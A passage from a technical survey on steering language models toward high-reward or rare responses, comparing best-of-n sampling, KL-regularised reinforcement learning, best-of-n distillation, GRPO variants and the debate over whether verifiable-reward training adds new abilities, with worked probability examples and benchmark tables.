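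### Sampling with retrieved examples

Prompting and selection work well together, because a prompt can make good responses common enough for best-of-n to find. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) combines the two, on the premise that no selection rule will succeed if the base model gives high-reward responses negligible probability.

For each request, their program retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the request and the task. The base model rewrites these examples in the format and style the task requires. The program then puts the rewritten examples in the prompt and runs ordinary best-of-n.

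Lei and colleagues tested the method on safety and mathematical reasoning with several base models. They report that it improves results at a given N and can match earlier results with a smaller N. They also analyse mathematically how examples in the prompt shift a model's output towards high-reward responses.

A group with unusual preferences would first need a collection of good examples. Its members could write some, or a developer could search for them by sampling. Finding one C under the old prompt takes 1,000 draws on average, but later requests can reuse it. In the rewriting step, the base model could easily remove the feature that made an example unusual.

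### What training changes if the optimum is the same

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and inference-time steering have the same optimum, the tilted distribution. If training reached that optimum for every prompt, the trained model would have the same support as the base model and the same probabilities as an ideal steering method with the same β. Training still changes several things that matter in practice.

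The most obvious difference is the number of samples needed for each answer. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution returns C 98.7 per cent of the time. A method that selects among base samples needs at least 987 draws on average to match that rate, whereas a model that has learned the distribution needs one. C has to be found during training before the model can learn to repeat it, but that search happens only once.

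Training also carries over from one prompt to another, because all prompts share the same weights. Selecting a good reply to one request doesn't improve the reply to the next, but a model that learns to affirm people's faith in one kind of conversation will probably do so more often in others. Good replies may be common in the first kind of conversation and almost absent in the others. The exact optimum doesn't include this effect, because it treats each prompt separately. Carry-over can also bring a token back into the top k on a prompt where the decoding rule used to exclude it.

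Repeated updates compound. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference model and trains again. Each round multiplies every probability by exp(r(y)) and rescales, so ten rounds multiply it by exp(10 · r(y)), the same as one round at β = 0.1. C's probability rises from 0.5 per cent after the first round to 98.7 per cent after the tenth, while D's stays at zero.

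A developer who checks only the divergence in the latest round of training would underestimate how far the model has moved from the original. If a model learns to imitate its own best-of-2 output exactly, and then does so again, the second version is equivalent to best-of-4 on the original. Ten such rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. The divergence of best-of-2 is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193 nats (*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, 2026). Ten rounds at 0.193 nats add up to 1.93, but the final model is 5.93 nats from the original.

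### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

A model can be trained to imitate best-of-N. *BOND* (2025) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) both aim for a model whose single response is as good as the best of N, to avoid sampling N responses for each prompt.

The simplest way to train on best-of-N outputs is to generate N responses to each training prompt and fine-tune the model on the best ones. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) describes this as the early approach and lists two later ones: direct preference optimisation on pairs of best and worst responses, and online reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using responses the model has just generated.

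Amini and colleagues first derive the distribution that best-of-n produces, then fine-tune the model to minimise its KL divergence from that distribution. When ties and repeated responses are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the base probability of y by N · F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is the share of base responses that score no higher. The divergence to minimise is then

KL(π ‖ π_N) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N − 1) · (average of ln F(y) under π) − ln N

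Minimising this is the same as maximising the average of ln F(y) minus KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(N − 1). Best-of-n distillation is therefore ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of a response's rank as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). At N = 16, β is 0.067.

This reward has a ceiling of zero, so a response with an inflated score gains no more than any other top-ranked response. The reward is also nearly flat at the top, where a response at the 99th percentile earns only 0.095 more than one at the 90th. A response at the 50th percentile earns 3.9 more than one at the 1st, so training mostly teaches the model to avoid poor responses.

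The direction of the divergence matters for rare answers. In the four-reply example, best-of-10 returns C about 1 per cent of the time. A model that never returned C but otherwise matched best-of-10 would have a divergence from it of only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. Training noise could easily hide such a small penalty. Fine-tuning on the winning responses can penalise the omission much more heavily, because the loss is the negative log-probability of each winner, which becomes very large if the training set contains a C and the model gives it almost no probability. But a small training set may not contain C.

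A distilled model is also trained toward a fixed target, the best-of-n distribution of the original model. *Beyond Static Best-of-N*, which studies recommending lists of items, re-estimates the target as the model improves and reports results above the limit set by the fixed target. This is the compounding described above, and the reward model's errors would compound too.

### Why outside text can teach a rare response

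In all these methods, the model learns only from its own samples. Fine-tuning on text written by someone else doesn't have this restriction, and the difference this makes is simple to calculate.

If each reply in the four-reply example has its own logit, expected reward changes with the logit of y at a rate of π(y) · [r(y) − average reward], so reinforcement learning pushes each logit in proportion to the reply's current probability. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses an update of the same form. Fine-tuning on a reply y instead raises its log-probability, which pushes y's logit up by 1 − π(y) and every other reply's logit down by that reply's probability.

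| Reply | Base probability | Push from reinforcement learning | Push from one written example of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.211 | −0.700 |
| B | 0.299 | +0.209 | −0.299 |
| C | 0.001 | +0.002 | +0.999 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning pushes B up over 100 times as hard as C, although C has twice the reward. Training on a written example of C pushes C up about 600 times as hard as reinforcement learning does, and the push is strongest when the example is least likely under the model. D has zero probability because the decoding rule excludes it, but the logits of its tokens are still finite. A developer could therefore train on a written example of D until the rule no longer excluded it.

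In the proxy-tuning experiments, a small model trained on written solutions learned to put its answers after four hash symbols, which the larger untuned models would hardly ever have done by chance.

Reward-based training is hardest when the task is unfamiliar to the model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially sparse when a model has not been exposed to a domain or a style of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that training in such cases needs external structure before the rewards become informative.

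Written examples can supply that structure. If a few of them raise C's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance that a batch of eight samples contains C rises from 0.8 per cent to 57 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise C's probability further. For a small community, however, getting these examples may mean asking its members to write them.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

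Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own samples can teach it anything new. The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a mathematics or programming problem, and rewards the correct ones.

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

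Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 with a study often called Limit-of-RLVR. They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, training often improved pass@1 but didn't improve pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it.

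Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. Average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the base model would nearly always solve both problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model would never solve the second.

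Wu and colleagues take the same side in *The Invisible Leash*, arguing that RLVR cannot discover solutions whose initial probability is zero, and that with large sampling budgets it generally loses access to more correct answers than it gains.

The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues instead that earlier training runs were too short. Its method trains models for much longer on varied tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The paper reports that the trained models solve some problems that the base model fails to solve at any number of attempts tested. The resets allow the kind of compounding described above, so we would expect a large change in probabilities.

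Evidence from 2026 suggests that much depends on the training algorithm. *CurveRL* (2026) compares untuned Qwen3 models with versions trained by GRPO and by two newer methods, MaxRL and CurveRL, the second of which changes how much weight each training problem receives. The figures are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
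|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.4 | 38.6 | 15.9 | 43.1 |
| GRPO | 16.2 | 37.5 | 24.6 | 44.4 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 54.8 |
| CurveRL | 17.4 | 42.1 | 24.9 | 56.1 |

GRPO fits Yue and colleagues' description, since it raised pass@1 by more than half at both model sizes but barely changed pass@64. The newer methods raised both scores, adding more than 11 points to pass@64 with the larger model. These results are evidence against the claim that RLVR can improve accuracy only by reducing variety, at least at 64 attempts.

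### How training loses rare correct answers

Plyusov and colleagues explain part of GRPO's weakness by the size of its groups. Let μ be the probability that an answer is correct, and let τ be the probability of a rare kind of correct answer, such as an unusual proof. An update can overlook the rare kind only if the group contains both right and wrong answers but no example of it. In a group of N, this has probability

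(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare kind doesn't appear. The other two exclude groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because the model learns nothing from them.

If a model answers correctly half the time (μ = 0.5) and gives a particular rare correct answer 1 per cent of the time (τ = 0.01), a group of sampled answers can produce an update but miss the rare one. The probability of this is 49 per cent for groups of two, 92 per cent for groups of eight, 72 per cent for groups of 32 and 8 per cent for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. Groups of a practical size tend to do the most harm, because the update makes the sampled correct answers more likely and can take probability from correct answers that were not sampled.

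Plyusov and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of them. On a set of competition problems and a test of instruction-following, GRPO had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 with groups of eight than with groups of two.

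F-GRPO multiplies each update by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group sampled for a problem and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.125, and a group with one gets 0.875. Training therefore puts less weight on what the model already does well. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, adding this weighting to GRPO raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent. Adding it to two related algorithms raised the score from 69.3 to 72.5 per cent for DAPO and from 73.2 to 76.8 per cent for CISPO.

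The same loss occurs with single words. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO steadily suppresses unlikely uses of "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Untuned models use these words often. Rewarding randomness in general made training collapse sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

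They instead added a penalty that protects unlikely tokens from updates that would make them even less likely, unless the tokens are so improbable that they look like noise. Qwen3-14B-Base then reached an average accuracy of 60.17 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable for about 3,000 steps. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the model can solve problems that were out of its reach before. The noise filter could also work against unusual preferences, since a word that only a small community uses may fall below the threshold.

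Training can preserve a model's rare correct answers more easily than it can find correct answers the model never samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that a model produces no correct samples on problems at the edge of its ability, so ordinary RLVR has nothing to reinforce there. The paper claims that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model trains on, can extend its ability past this edge. Its test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

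### What a finite number of attempts can show

That criterion is practical, but it can't show that the base model had no chance of success. After 256 failures in a row, the chance of success on each attempt could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent, and after 64 failures it could be as high as 4.6 per cent.

Chance can also make a problem look newly solved after training. Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After 256 attempts at each, about eight problems would remain unsolved, and the same model would solve most of those with another 256 attempts. A fair comparison therefore has to run the base model a second time, and count the problems that only the base model solved as well as those that only the trained model solved.

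There is also no natural value of k at which to stop. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in several areas with checkable answers, the share of problems solved at least once grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The base model's score may still be rising at the largest k anyone has tried. In the *CurveRL* results, the untuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 43.1 per cent with 64, a gain of about 4.5 points per doubling. If that rate continued, the untuned model would need roughly 470 attempts to match the 56.1 per cent that CurveRL reached with 64. Such extrapolations are unreliable, but this one suggests that CurveRL's gain at k = 64 could be equivalent to drawing about seven times as many samples from the untuned model.

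Researchers who have both models' token probabilities could estimate the base model's chance of answering correctly without waiting for it to succeed. They would sample responses from the trained model, divide the base model's probability for each correct response by the trained model's, count each wrong response as zero, and average over all samples. The result estimates the base model's total probability of giving any of the correct responses that the trained model can produce. For example, if half the trained model's responses are correct and their ratios average one in 10,000, the estimate is one in 20,000. A few unusually high ratios can dominate the average, so an accurate estimate may need many samples.

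In that example, both sides of the dispute would have a point. The base model could already solve the problem, so training only made a correct answer more likely. But best-of-n would need about 14,000 samples from the base model for an even chance of getting a correct answer, while the trained model needs one sample.
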